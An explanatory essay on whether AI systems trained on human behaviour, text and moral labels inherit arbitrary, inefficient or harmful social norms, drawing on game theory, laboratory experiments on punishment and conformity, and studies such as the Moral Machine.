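# Do AI Systems Trained on Human Data Inherit Pointless or Harmful Social Norms?

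## Norms, dilemmas and policies learned from data

Many AI systems learn how to behave from people. A driving system may train on recordings of human drivers, and a chatbot trains on text that people wrote and then on people's ratings of its answers. These records reflect people's skills and also the rules they follow about dress, food, queueing, fairness and manners. Some of these rules protect people from harm, others have no discernible use, and some leave the groups that keep them worse off. A system that reproduces human behaviour closely may reproduce all three kinds. Developers often judge such a system by comparing it with the same human behaviour, so they can mistake a bad rule it has copied for a success.

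Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have each worked on parts of this problem, in vocabularies that overlap without quite matching.

### Norms, conventions and sanctions

A social norm is a shared rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. This definition is close to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out. In her account, a person follows a norm only if they expect that enough other people conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people think they ought to conform, and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). Brushing your teeth in the morning is a habit rather than a norm, because most people would carry on if they learned that nobody else did it. A norm can also exist where hardly anyone visibly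 obeys it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that they would not have to share their prey. The sharing norm explains why they hunted alone, but a recording of the hunts would show no sharing.

A convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem that another regularity could also have solved. In a coordination problem, people gain by fitting their choices together and can do so in more than one way. Driving on the right is the usual example. The definition comes from the philosopher David Lewis. *Convention for One* (2026) still describes his 1969 account as arguably the received view. Lewis's definition requires conventions to be arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains, a regularity counts only if there is a rival regularity that everyone would prefer to follow if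 nearly everyone else did.

Self-interest is enough to keep a convention going, since a driver who expects oncoming cars on one side will want to keep to the other. But norms often require something that is not in a person's immediate interest. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of carrying one's rubbish home instead of dropping it in the street. The two categories overlap, and driving on the right is plainly both a convention and a norm. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms because people reproach anyone who departs from them. Margaret Gilbert objected that a tendency is not enough, and that his definition leaves out something essential to conventions.

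A sanction is an act of approval or disapproval, such as a frown or a prison sentence, that rewards or punishes another's behaviour. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, stress that a sanction affects more people than its target, because everyone who sees it or hears gossip about it learns what the group will not accept. Sanctions help maintain norms but are not strictly necessary, since people often follow a norm even when nobody could catch them breaking it.

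### Social dilemmas and moral dilemmas

Social dilemmas and moral dilemmas are different, and the shared word causes confusion. A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. In *Social Dilemmas*, Dawes (1980) gave the example of pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, when the city asked residents to cycle or walk. One more car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident is better off driving, whatever the neighbours do. Yet if everyone drives, everyone breathes worse air than if everyone had cycled. This need not be a moral dilemma, since the residents may all agree on what ought to happen.

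A moral dilemma is a choice between options that each breach some moral consideration, such as harming one person to save five. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who felt equally bound to join the fight against Germany and to stay with his mother, who had no other consolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* adds that in a genuine dilemma, neither requirement overrides the other. A moral dilemma need not depend on other people's choices, and the student would still be torn if he were the only young man in France.

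A language model's answers about harming one person to save five are therefore not direct evidence of whether it would cooperate in Eugene. Norms also play different roles in the two kinds of dilemma. In a moral dilemma the norms themselves may conflict, whereas in a social dilemma a norm of cooperation can change what people want to do. On Bicchieri's account, someone who knows of the norm and expects others to follow it comes to prefer cooperating, which turns the situation into a coordination problem.

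### Ways of learning a policy

A policy is the learned mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. It can be a small table or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to obtain more reward. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, describe one common algorithm, Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries a random one, and corrects its estimates from the results, without anyone showing it what to do. If other agents are present, their behaviour is part of the environment, so the learned policy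 adapts to whatever they happen to punish or reward.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded behaviour and needs no reward. Developers collect pairs of situations and responses, such as the view from a car and how the driver turned the wheel, and adjust the policy until it gives the recorded response a high probability in each situation. A model can learn moral judgements the same way, from scenarios that people have labelled permissible or impermissible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers from behaviour the rewards that the actor seems to pursue, and developers can then train a policy to pursue them. That policy can depart from the recorded actions when it finds a better way to achieve the same goal, but it will pursue the wrong goal if the algorithm inferred the wrong rewards.

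In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. It learns in the same way from sentences that state a norm, obey it or complain about it. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative answers, the rankings train a scoring model, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Tennant and colleagues count it as a strength that rankings can carry values that nobody knows how to write down, but they warn that raters disagree and cultures differ, so the choice of raters affects what the model learns. In a variant called Constitutional AI, another language model rates the answers, prompted with written principles.

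A low rating looks much like a sanction, but Leibo and colleagues distinguish sanctions, which are messages whose meaning people have to learn, from rewards in reinforcement learning, which are quantities for the agent to maximise. A rater may mark an answer down because it would hurt someone or because it offends local manners, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Arbitrary, silly, inefficient, harmful

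People who call a norm pointless may have any of four complaints in mind, and the complaints come apart.

A norm is arbitrary if a different rule could have served in its place. Arbitrary norms can still be important. For example, a country could choose either side of the road for driving, but it matters a great deal that everyone drives on the same side.

A silly rule is an enforced rule whose observance has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, apart from the effort of following it. The term comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which takes its example from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep finished arrows warm. Smoking may harden the shaft, but it seems to do nothing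 for the feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used 9. When one man made his arrows far too long and put bright feathers on them, the others mocked him, which is good evidence that these practices are rules and not just habits. A machine that learned only what makes an arrow fly would break these rules, while one that copied everything would spend much of its time on practices with no direct benefit.

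Silly rules can help a group, depending on how much its members lose by signaling that they would punish violations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents who were unsure how many others would punish violations. Each silly rule gave them extra low-stakes chances to find out. When signaling barely reduced agents' payoffs, groups with many silly rules were better at surviving an unfounded loss of confidence in enforcement. When signaling reduced payoffs by 0.02 per interaction, compared with a stake of 1 in the interactions that mattered, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly.

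A norm is inefficient, or in economists' terms not Pareto-optimal, if an available alternative would leave someone better off and no one worse off. Such norms can persist, and Bicchieri points to corruption, whose enormous costs are not enough on their own to end it.

A harmful norm leaves the group worse off than having no norm on the matter. Duelling is a plausible case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on norms also cites experiments in which peer punishment sustains wasteful contributions. Harm is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires a comparison with a group that has no such rule, which can be hard to find outside the laboratory.

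Silly rules are also called spurious norms, but they differ from spurious correlations. A spurious correlation appears in a sample but does not hold in general, so more data from the same group will tend to remove it. More data will only confirm a spurious norm, because the group's members really do enforce the rule, however little it achieves. If the ethnographers had happened to film every arrow-maker facing the river, a model might copy that too, but it would be a spurious correlation, because no Awá man would mock a neighbour for facing the forest.

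Telling norms apart from individual habits requires attention to sanctions, and current language models are poor at it. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer model among agents that refused to share their reasoning unless the newcomer followed an unstated, made-up rule, such as including a certain symbol. Individual agents also had quirks that nobody enforced. Newcomers with an added module for working out the rule copied the quirks too, in many cases more often than they followed the rule. Some quirks took many words, such as opening with a sonnet. Newcomers copied these despite having a limit of 200 words, and both their answers and their rule-following got worse.

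### A worse norm that gets the better score

A small game shows why an inefficient norm is hard to detect from inside the group that keeps it. Two players each choose A or B without consulting. The payoffs are:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 3 each | 0 each |
| **Play B** | 0 each | 2 each |

Suppose everyone in a group plays B. Each member gets 2 from every meeting. Anyone who switches to A while the others play B gets 0, so nobody has a reason to switch alone. Game theorists call this a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone does worse. Everyone playing A is also a strict equilibrium, and it is better for everyone.

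A policy trained to imitate records of this group learns to play B. It matches the human choice every time on fresh records and earns 2 a round in live play with group members. A policy that plays A never matches the human choice and earns 0. Reinforcement learning also leads to B, because an agent that practises against B-players gets no reward for playing A. In any test against that group, the policy with the worse norm therefore does better on accuracy, reward and, very likely, its partners' approval.

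The verdict is correct among B-players, where B is the best move. The loss appears only when the other players change. Two copies of the trained policy that meet each other will both play B and get 2 each, although only their training keeps them from playing A and getting 3 each. To detect this loss, a tester has to compare a whole group playing A with a whole group playing B.

It is also hard for a group to switch from B to A. In a group of ten people who meet in random pairs, a member does better with A than with B only if at least four of the other nine already play A. Even then, the A-players earn less than they did when everyone played B, and they earn more only once eight of the ten have switched. Leibo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using payoffs. In their theory, people act on the weight of precedent, one dissenter adds very little to it, and a convention generally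 changes only when many people move together.

In this game, B is an arbitrary norm because A would have coordinated the group too, and an inefficient one because A would have given a better result. B is not silly, since matching one's partner directly affects both players. It is also not harmful, and a group can be right to value it even though A is better, because players who tossed coins with no norm would average 1.25, well below the 2 they get under B.

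The A/B game is not a social dilemma either, because once everyone plays A, nobody is tempted to switch. The only difficulty is getting everyone to play A. Its payoffs can look like those of the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In the version Tennant and colleagues use, mutual cooperation also pays 3 and mutual defection 2, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. Cooperation breaks down because each player is tempted to exploit the other.

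### Two bodies of evidence

One of two approaches to studying inherited norms is to examine systems trained on human data: policies that copy recorded play, models that learn from people's moral labels, and language models. This work can show whether a pattern found in people also appears in the machine. It is less able to show whether the pattern was ever pointless or harmful, because nobody has a table of payoffs outside a designed game. The causes of a pattern are also hard to separate when a model has learned from a large share of everything people have published.

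Others build agents that learn only from one another, by reinforcement, in artificial worlds. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), for instance, agents forage for berries under taboos, including one on a harmless berry. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they know exactly which rule is pointless, and they can run the same world with and without it. Such experiments are therefore good evidence of how learning can establish a rule and how the rule then affects the group. But they contain no human behaviour, so they cannot show that a machine inherited anything from people.

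Tennant and colleagues list "inefficient norms in dilemma environments" among the risks of learning morality from the bottom up, which they take to include learning from human behaviour and human rankings. Their evidence for this risk comes from selfish reinforcement learners, each trained to maximise its own score, rather than systems trained on human data. They also observe in that passage that humans playing the same games find ways to cooperate, which suggests that human data might be a remedy in these games.

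When language models interact in a group, as the newcomers and their hosts did in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, the rules they follow may come from the human text they were trained on, from the interaction or from the experimenter's instructions. To make the training text an unlikely source, Wynn and colleagues invented rules that the models were unlikely to have seen before, such as replacing "because" with "brimble".

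## How harmful norms persist in human groups

In the A/B game, the group keeps playing B without any punishment because each player does best by matching the others. Many harmful norms lack this incentive. A duel over an insult is dangerous for the man who fights it, whatever his neighbours do, and he would rather stay at home if refusing had no consequences. Something has to make refusing worse than complying, and the obvious candidate is punishment.

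### Punishment can stabilise almost any rule

Punishment is itself a puzzle, because punishers usually have to sacrifice something. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that people who punish free-riders benefit the whole group, so members who cooperate but don't punish get the same benefits without that sacrifice. If the more successful behaviour spreads, punishers become rarer, and cooperation may decline too. This is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

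In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed that punishment can sustain even a harmful rule. They modelled people who follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. As a simplified example, suppose that all ten members of a group behave this way and that each punishment takes 1 unit from its target. A member who breaks the rule is punished by the other nine and loses 9 units, so members are better off obeying any rule that takes less than 9 units to follow. A member who obeys but doesn't punish an offender avoids the small loss that comes with punishing, but is then punished too. As long as everyone obeys, nobody has to punish, so members lose very little by maintaining the threat.

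This calculation leaves out the rule's effect on the group. The title includes "anything else" because members would stick to a rule that made everybody ill as firmly as to one that fed the hungry, provided the two were equally burdensome to follow.

Researchers dispute how often people punish non-punishers, and *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) questions the assumption that they do. But *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) mentions two clear cases: student honour codes under which anyone who fails to report a cheat is also guilty, and cultures of honour in which a man who declines to take revenge is branded a coward and may be attacked again. More fundamentally, the 1992 result concerns norms that everyone already enforces, so it doesn't explain how a group comes to enforce a bad rule in the first place.

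### A game in which giving makes the group poorer

*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would use punishment to enforce a harmful rule. The experiment was based on the public goods game, a standard laboratory social dilemma in which each of four players receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. Each player then gets back a fixed amount, called the return, for every unit in the pot. In the usual version, the return is high enough that the group gains from every contribution, although the contributor loses. Earlier experiments had found that players contribute more when they can punish each other.

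Abbink and colleagues lowered the return until the group no longer gained. With a return of 0.2, a player who contributes one unit gets 0.2 back and loses 0.8. The other three players receive 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total, so the group loses 0.2 overall. The table compares this with a return of 0.25, which they also used, and with 0.4, which makes the game an ordinary social dilemma.

| Return | Net cost to the giver, per unit | Effect on the group, per unit |
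|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

A player who cares only about money does better by giving if the expected punishment for withholding a unit exceeds the amount in the middle column. At a return of 0.2, that amount is 0.8. This is only a little higher than in the ordinary dilemma, even though giving now destroys wealth instead of creating it, so punishment strong enough to sustain a good norm may well be strong enough to sustain a bad one.

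The experiment involved 232 students in Melbourne, in 58 groups that each played 20 rounds. Each round, players received 30 units and could contribute up to 20. The experimenters tested each of the two returns with and without punishment, making four treatments. Where punishment was available, players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from any of them. The experimenters reshuffled the players' labels every round, which made it hard to take revenge on a particular punisher.

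Punishment raised contributions in both games. At a return of 0.2, players contributed an average of 3.4 units a round with punishment and 0.7 without it. At 0.25, where contributions neither helped nor hurt the group as a whole, the averages were 5.6 and 1.6. Contributions started high in all four treatments, then decayed in the two without punishment and settled at a higher level in the two with it. About 72 per cent of the players who could punish did so at least once, and they mostly punished low contributors.

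At a return of 0.2, players in groups with punishment earned 10.8 units less over the whole experiment than players in groups without it. That is under 2 per cent of the 600 units each player received, and it excludes losses from the punishment itself. It equals the loss from contributing an extra 2.7 units a round for 20 rounds, with 0.2 lost on each unit. Each penalty point destroyed another 4 units, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Over the first 19 rounds, groups handed out between 1 and 277 points, with a mean of 39 and a median of 12. On average, enforcing the norm therefore destroyed more units than following it did, although a few very punitive groups account for much of that.

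Players may not have contributed only to avoid penalties. Across both returns, players who contributed less than their partners received 0.85 more penalty points a round than those who contributed more, a loss of about 2.5 units. Avoiding that loss would justify contributing roughly three units, but not ten or twenty. Some players contributed large amounts, so they probably had other reasons.

Abbink and colleagues looked for those reasons in a second experiment. They showed 115 new subjects the instructions for the 0.2 game and asked how socially appropriate each possible contribution was. Subjects could earn an extra 10 dollars by choosing the most common answer, so they had to consider what other people would think. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although any contribution left the group worse off. Subjects tended to approve of contributions above 5 units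 and disapprove of those below, whether or not the game allowed punishment. The norm therefore did not depend on punishment to exist, but without punishment it had little lasting effect on what people did.

Some of these subjects also saw the first 19 rounds of a real game before answering. Among the 30 who saw a game with punishment, those who saw more penalties tended to give harsher judgments of contributing nothing (a rank correlation of 0.67). This suggests that people treat punishment as evidence of what a group expects, although groups that punished more may also have differed in other ways.

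The players most likely brought the norm with them. In a survey after the game, they mostly attributed their penalties to fairness or a wish to raise contributions, and rarely to spite. Abbink and colleagues suggest that people follow simple rules about actions, such as "share" or "do your part", without working out the consequences each time. These rules serve people well in most settings, but the experiment changed the payoff that made them useful. The researchers could not tell whether the players were following a social norm or a personal moral commitment that they would have kept regardless of what others thought.

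### Enforcing a norm that one privately rejects

The second experiment paid subjects for guessing the common answer, so it measured what they expected others to say. A group could give the same answers even if hardly any of its members privately supported the norm. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people reject a view but wrongly believe that most others accept it, and act on that belief. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) cite a 1968 survey in which most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

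A norm that rests only on such a mistake should be fragile. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, everybody admires the emperor's non-existent clothes until one child laughs. Centola and colleagues asked what would happen if people who privately doubted the clothes also attacked anyone who laughed. They explain these attacks by suggesting that people who comply under pressure worry that others will see through them, and criticising someone else is an easy way to look sincere. The criticism then puts pressure on other doubters to comply, which gives them the same reason to criticise.

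They built a simulation of 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Nearly all the agents opposed the norm, with the strength of their convictions spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. A few true believers could not be swayed. An opponent complied once the share of neighbours enforcing the norm, minus the share enforcing its opposite, exceeded the opponent's conviction. To start enforcing the norm as well, an opponent needed that difference to be 0.125 higher, equivalent to one more neighbour out of eight. At the start, all the opponents broke the norm and nobody enforced anything.

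Suppose three believers stand in a horizontal row. The agents directly above and below the middle one each have all three among their eight neighbours, so they face pressure of 3/8, or 0.375. That is enough to make an opponent enforce the norm if their conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two-thirds of opponents. If both agents enforce it, the agents next to them also face three enforcers, and the process repeats. Eventually the whole population enforces a norm that almost all of it opposes, and enforcement no longer depends on the believers.

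The outcome depended heavily on which agents could see each other. Five believers scattered at random failed to start a cascade, because a single enforcing neighbour supplied pressure of only 0.125, not quite enough to make even the weakest opponent enforce the norm. When every agent could see every other, believers had to make up about a third of the population to start a cascade. Replacing more than a tenth of the local ties with random long-distance ones also prevented cascades. In each case, opponents saw more accurately how little support the norm had. Adding as many diehard opponents as there were believers did not prevent cascades.

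Sincere belief could make the norm collapse. In one version of the model by Centola and colleagues, agents who had enforced the norm for a long time gradually came to believe in it. They then had no doubts to hide, so they stopped criticising others, and the pressure on the remaining doubters fell. In the reported run, two-thirds of the population ended up refusing to comply.

The simulation's key assumption, which it cannot test, is that people who give in to pressure go on to apply it. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) tested this on students who thought they were at a wine tasting. Each student tasted three samples. A and B were the same wine, and C was that wine with vinegar added. Before giving a rating, the student saw four others praise A and rank B below even the vinegared wine. A computer simulated these four, as well as a sixth taster who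 afterwards rated A and B equally.

Of the 51 students, 27 rated B below A. Everyone then graded the other tasters' abilities, either anonymously or in front of the group. Students who had gone along with the majority graded the lone dissenter below the conforming tasters in public, but above them when grading anonymously. Students who had not conformed preferred the dissenter in both conditions.

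Some of the 27 may sincerely have preferred A, since 11 students preferred B despite the pressure. A second study avoided this problem by measuring private opinion directly. Its 76 participants read a passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible, which the experimenters attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Students who graded it privately gave it between a C and a D on average, while those who graded it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it about a B minus. Again, the more students had praised the text, the more they favoured fellow admirers over a lone critic, and the effect was stronger when their grades were public.

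Pressure of this kind has limits. In a pilot study, the students disagreed when the simulated tasters praised the vinegar-tainted wine. Willer and colleagues suggest that people may need some doubt about the right answer before they conform, unless the pressure is more intense. Enforcement also has to be convincing. A third study by Willer and colleagues found that observers take enforcement as a sign of genuine support, but Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) argue in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that audiences are often alert to the ulterior motive. If so, people with something to hide may draw suspicion by criticising others, and many norms may get less enforcement than the emperor's dilemma would suggest.

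### Learning how to punish

Newcomers to a group have to learn both its rules and how its members respond to violations. Some groups confront offenders, while others gossip about them, avoid them or do nothing. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (Désilets, Brisson and colleagues, 2026) studied how people learn these responses. The researchers asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would react to 17 violations, such as swearing at a children's daycare. The participants then guessed how other people had reacted to 22 new violations and saw the real answers, which the researchers had selected so that about two-thirds showed the same type of punishment. Finally, the participants answered the original 17 questions again.

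Participants became more likely to choose the kind of response they had mostly seen. Among those who saw mostly gossip, the estimated probability of choosing gossip rose from 2.6 to 6.0 per cent, compared with a rise of about one percentage point in the other groups. The shifts towards avoidance and confrontation were smaller. The observed violations were different from the tested ones, so participants had learned more than how to respond to a specific violation, such as swearing at a daycare.

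These are small changes in what people said they would do, and nearly all the participants were women. No comparison group saw mostly inaction, so part of the general rise in punishment could have come from answering the questions twice. But participants' average ratings of how inappropriate the violations were did not change. People can apparently adopt a group's way of punishing without coming to think worse of the behaviour it punishes, and a norm with little private support depends on newcomers doing this.

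### Can a bad norm pay for itself?

A custom that wastes money may still be worthwhile if it brings people together. Economists regard holiday gifts as inefficient because recipients often value them at less than they cost, but exchanging them may build relationships that are worth more than the waste. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) tests for such a benefit in the game with a return of 0.2. The players were students in Japan who kept the same labels throughout and so could build reputations. Depending on the treatment, after each round they could pay 4 units to take 12 from another player, pay 4 units to give another player 12, do either, or do neither.

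| Options after contributing | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 29.2 |
| Punishment only | 5.4 | 25.9 |
| Reward only | 7.2 | 40.6 |
| Both | 10.8 | 36.6 |

Players contributed and earned more when they could reward each other, and they mainly rewarded high contributors. When both options were available, the groups that contributed most also earned most. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that people keep up the wasteful norm to build goodwill, which they expect others to return later.

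The gain came from the rewards, though, each of which created 8 new units. Players would have earned still more by rewarding each other and contributing nothing. Showing that the bad norm itself was useful would require evidence that players reward each other much less without it, and a follow-up experiment suggests otherwise. When the instructions stressed that contributions made the group poorer, average contributions in groups that could reward and punish fell by a third, from 14.0 to 9.3 units. Players rewarded each other almost exactly as often as before and earned slightly more, so weakening the norm did not visibly harm the relationships it was supposed to support. Still, contributions remained high among people who had just calculated for themselves that contributing was wasteful, so explaining the waste is not enough to end such a norm.

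The Japanese results also qualify those from Melbourne. In Japan, punishment alone raised contributions only from 3.9 to 5.4, which was not statistically significant. With just eight or nine groups in each treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants there also punished less often than they rewarded.

### What an observer would record

Suppose an observer films a group in which a norm of wasteful giving is fully established. People contribute round after round. They penalise those who hold back and seldom penalise generous players. When asked what is appropriate, members say that everyone should contribute, and they justify the penalties as fair. Any members who privately think the practice is foolish may be among the first to criticise a defector in public. The observer would find that behaviour, punishment and stated approval all support the harmful norm,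 but could not tell from them what purpose, if any, it serves.

As in the A/B game, a policy trained on these records would learn the group's norm, and we could see the harm only by comparing the group with one without the norm. Anonymous interviews could at least show whether members privately reject the norm, as the anonymous grades did at the wine tasting.

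## What human moral labels record

Developers can ask a group's members what is right, or collect judgments people have already written down, and use the answers as training labels. These labels can record disapproval that film of the group's behavior would miss, because people can condemn a practice that everyone around them follows. But somebody has to word the question, decide which answers to allow, choose who will respond and combine the replies. Each of these decisions can change the norm the model learns.

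### Lessons from a comic strip

*Goofus & Gallant* has appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name shows whether an action is meant to be right or wrong. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They excluded older strips because social conventions had changed a great deal since the early ones. They labelled everything Gallant did as normative and everything Goofus did as non-normative, and replaced the characters' names with pronouns.

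After training on half of the sentences, Frazier and colleagues' best model matched the strip's labels on 90.8 per cent of the other half. Twenty people who judged sentences from the strip matched its labels 81.8 per cent of the time. The correct answer was whatever the magazine's writers had made Gallant do, and the model had been trained on almost 700 of their examples, so its higher score doesn't mean that it was better at identifying good behaviour. Frazier and colleagues point out that the strip reflects American values, and that anyone who swapped the labels could train a model to prefer bad behaviour. That model would presumably score just as well on a test with swapped labels.

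The labels also don't separate harm from bad manners. If Goofus pushed a smaller child in one strip and put his elbows on the table in another, the sentences describing the two acts would get the same label.

The researchers then tested the model on other stories, including plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, after removing plots that were overtly racist or misogynistic. Without further training, the model that had done best on the strip agreed with human labellers on 74.1 per cent of the plots. The detailed results imply that about 74 per cent of the plots had the same label, so a program that gave every plot that label would have done equally well. On summaries of science fiction stories, the best model scored 73.1 per cent, compared with about 63 per cent for giving every summary the most common label.

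The human labellers were told to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. In Bicchieri's terms, this is a question about empirical expectations, not normative ones. Bribery may be unsurprising in a corrupt office even if everyone there disapproves of it. The twenty people who judged the comic strip had the same instructions, which may explain some of their disagreement with it.

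### Describing a feature and judging a breach

Suppose a school bans meals with a lot of fried food. To automate the rule, a developer could ask people whether each meal photo shows a lot of fried food, and count every "yes" as a violation. But Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people answer differently when asked whether the meal breaks the rule.

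The researchers wrote four fictional codes, covering clothing at work or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code listed three features, and having any one of them was a violation. The pet code, for example, prohibited dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each version of the task. In the descriptive version, labellers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a labeller answered "yes" to any of them. In the normative version, labellers read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision.

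Descriptive labellers, who didn't know they were judging violations, reported more of them than labellers who did know. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. It was widest in close cases, such as a skirt that only some people would call short. Of the meals on which at least a fifth of the descriptive labellers disagreed with the rest, 63 per cent got significantly different labels in the two versions.

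For 11 of the 12 features, people judging a breach were less likely to report the feature itself, so the gap did not arise simply because one "yes" out of three was enough for a violation. Telling the descriptive labellers the setting, such as an office or school for the clothes, did not close the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that people judging a breach give the benefit of the doubt because they worry a wrong verdict could hurt someone, whereas they see a wrong description as a mere inaccuracy.

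The researchers trained models on each kind of label and tested them against new normative labels. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people had found none. Their accuracy fell by about as much as it did when 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels were corrupted. For forum comments, switching from descriptive to normative labels improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while using a larger model with descriptive labels improved accuracy by only 2.1 per cent.

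The people who knew the rule applied it more leniently, so a model trained this way has not inherited a harsh norm from people. The developer's choice of question left out part of the norm. How much is left out will vary, since the researchers deliberately picked items in which at least one of the features was arguably present, and an ordinary collection would probably contain fewer close cases.

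Normative labels can include the labellers' prejudices. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that asking only for facts instead gives a false impression of objectivity. They recommend collecting judgments under conditions designed to reduce bias, but admit that this is much more expensive.

### Forty million choices about crashes

Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016, had to choose who would die, whereas the people who judged meals and dogs could always answer that nothing was wrong. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and kill one of two groups, and the visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, most of which focused on a particular trait, such as the victims' age, sex or social status. The software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve,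 whether one group was inside it, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million choices.

Because several traits changed at once, the researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much one trait affects the chance of being spared, averaged over all the others. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so the younger side survived about three times out of four. Visitors had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. They also slightly preferred that the car stay on course, which resembles the omission bias that researchers have looked for in language models.

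These preferences varied between societies. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries. In countries with more economic inequality, people favoured high-status characters more strongly. Awad and colleagues suggest that the inequality people see every day may shape their preferences, or that the strength of a country's egalitarian norms may affect both its economy and its votes. In either case, a model trained on the votes would learn something about the existing social order.

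Awad and colleagues do not propose simply following participants' preferences. They warn that the participants chose to take part and may not represent their countries. They also note that a German ethics commission's guidelines prohibit distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data.

### From votes to a policy

Other researchers used the votes to build a system that makes the choice itself. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million people, or 14 each on average. They described each outcome as a list of numbers, such as how many people die and how old they are. From a voter's choices, they estimated a weight for each number, and the voter's score for an outcome is the weighted sum:

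score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Noothigattu and colleagues then averaged the weights over all voters. In a crash, the car would score each available outcome and choose the one with the highest score. They proved that, for models of this kind, the same outcome would win under many common voting rules, so the car would not need to simulate an election. They intended the system only for cases when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle the matter.

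Suppose such a car must hit either an executive or a homeless person, and the two outcomes are otherwise identical. The two scores then differ only in the term for social status. If the average weight on status is even slightly positive, the car will spare the executive every time, turning a weak tendency among the voters into a strict rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues cite an argument that combining many people's views could produce better moral decisions than any one person's, because individual mistakes would cancel out. This works when the mistakes point in different directions. If most of the people share a prejudice, averaging preserves it, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of it.

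Developers could instead leave out the suspect features. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* analysed responses from 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas, but omitted sex, fitness and social status because the ethical theories it compared do not distinguish between people on those grounds. Omitting these features would keep a status rule out of a policy, but the justification would come from moral theory rather than from the votes.

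### Did the voters mean it?

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the Moral Machine never let people say that a car should ignore personal features. They asked British and American participants the questions with and without that option. When participants had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7 per cent chose to save the women. When they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did. About 80 per cent wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people.

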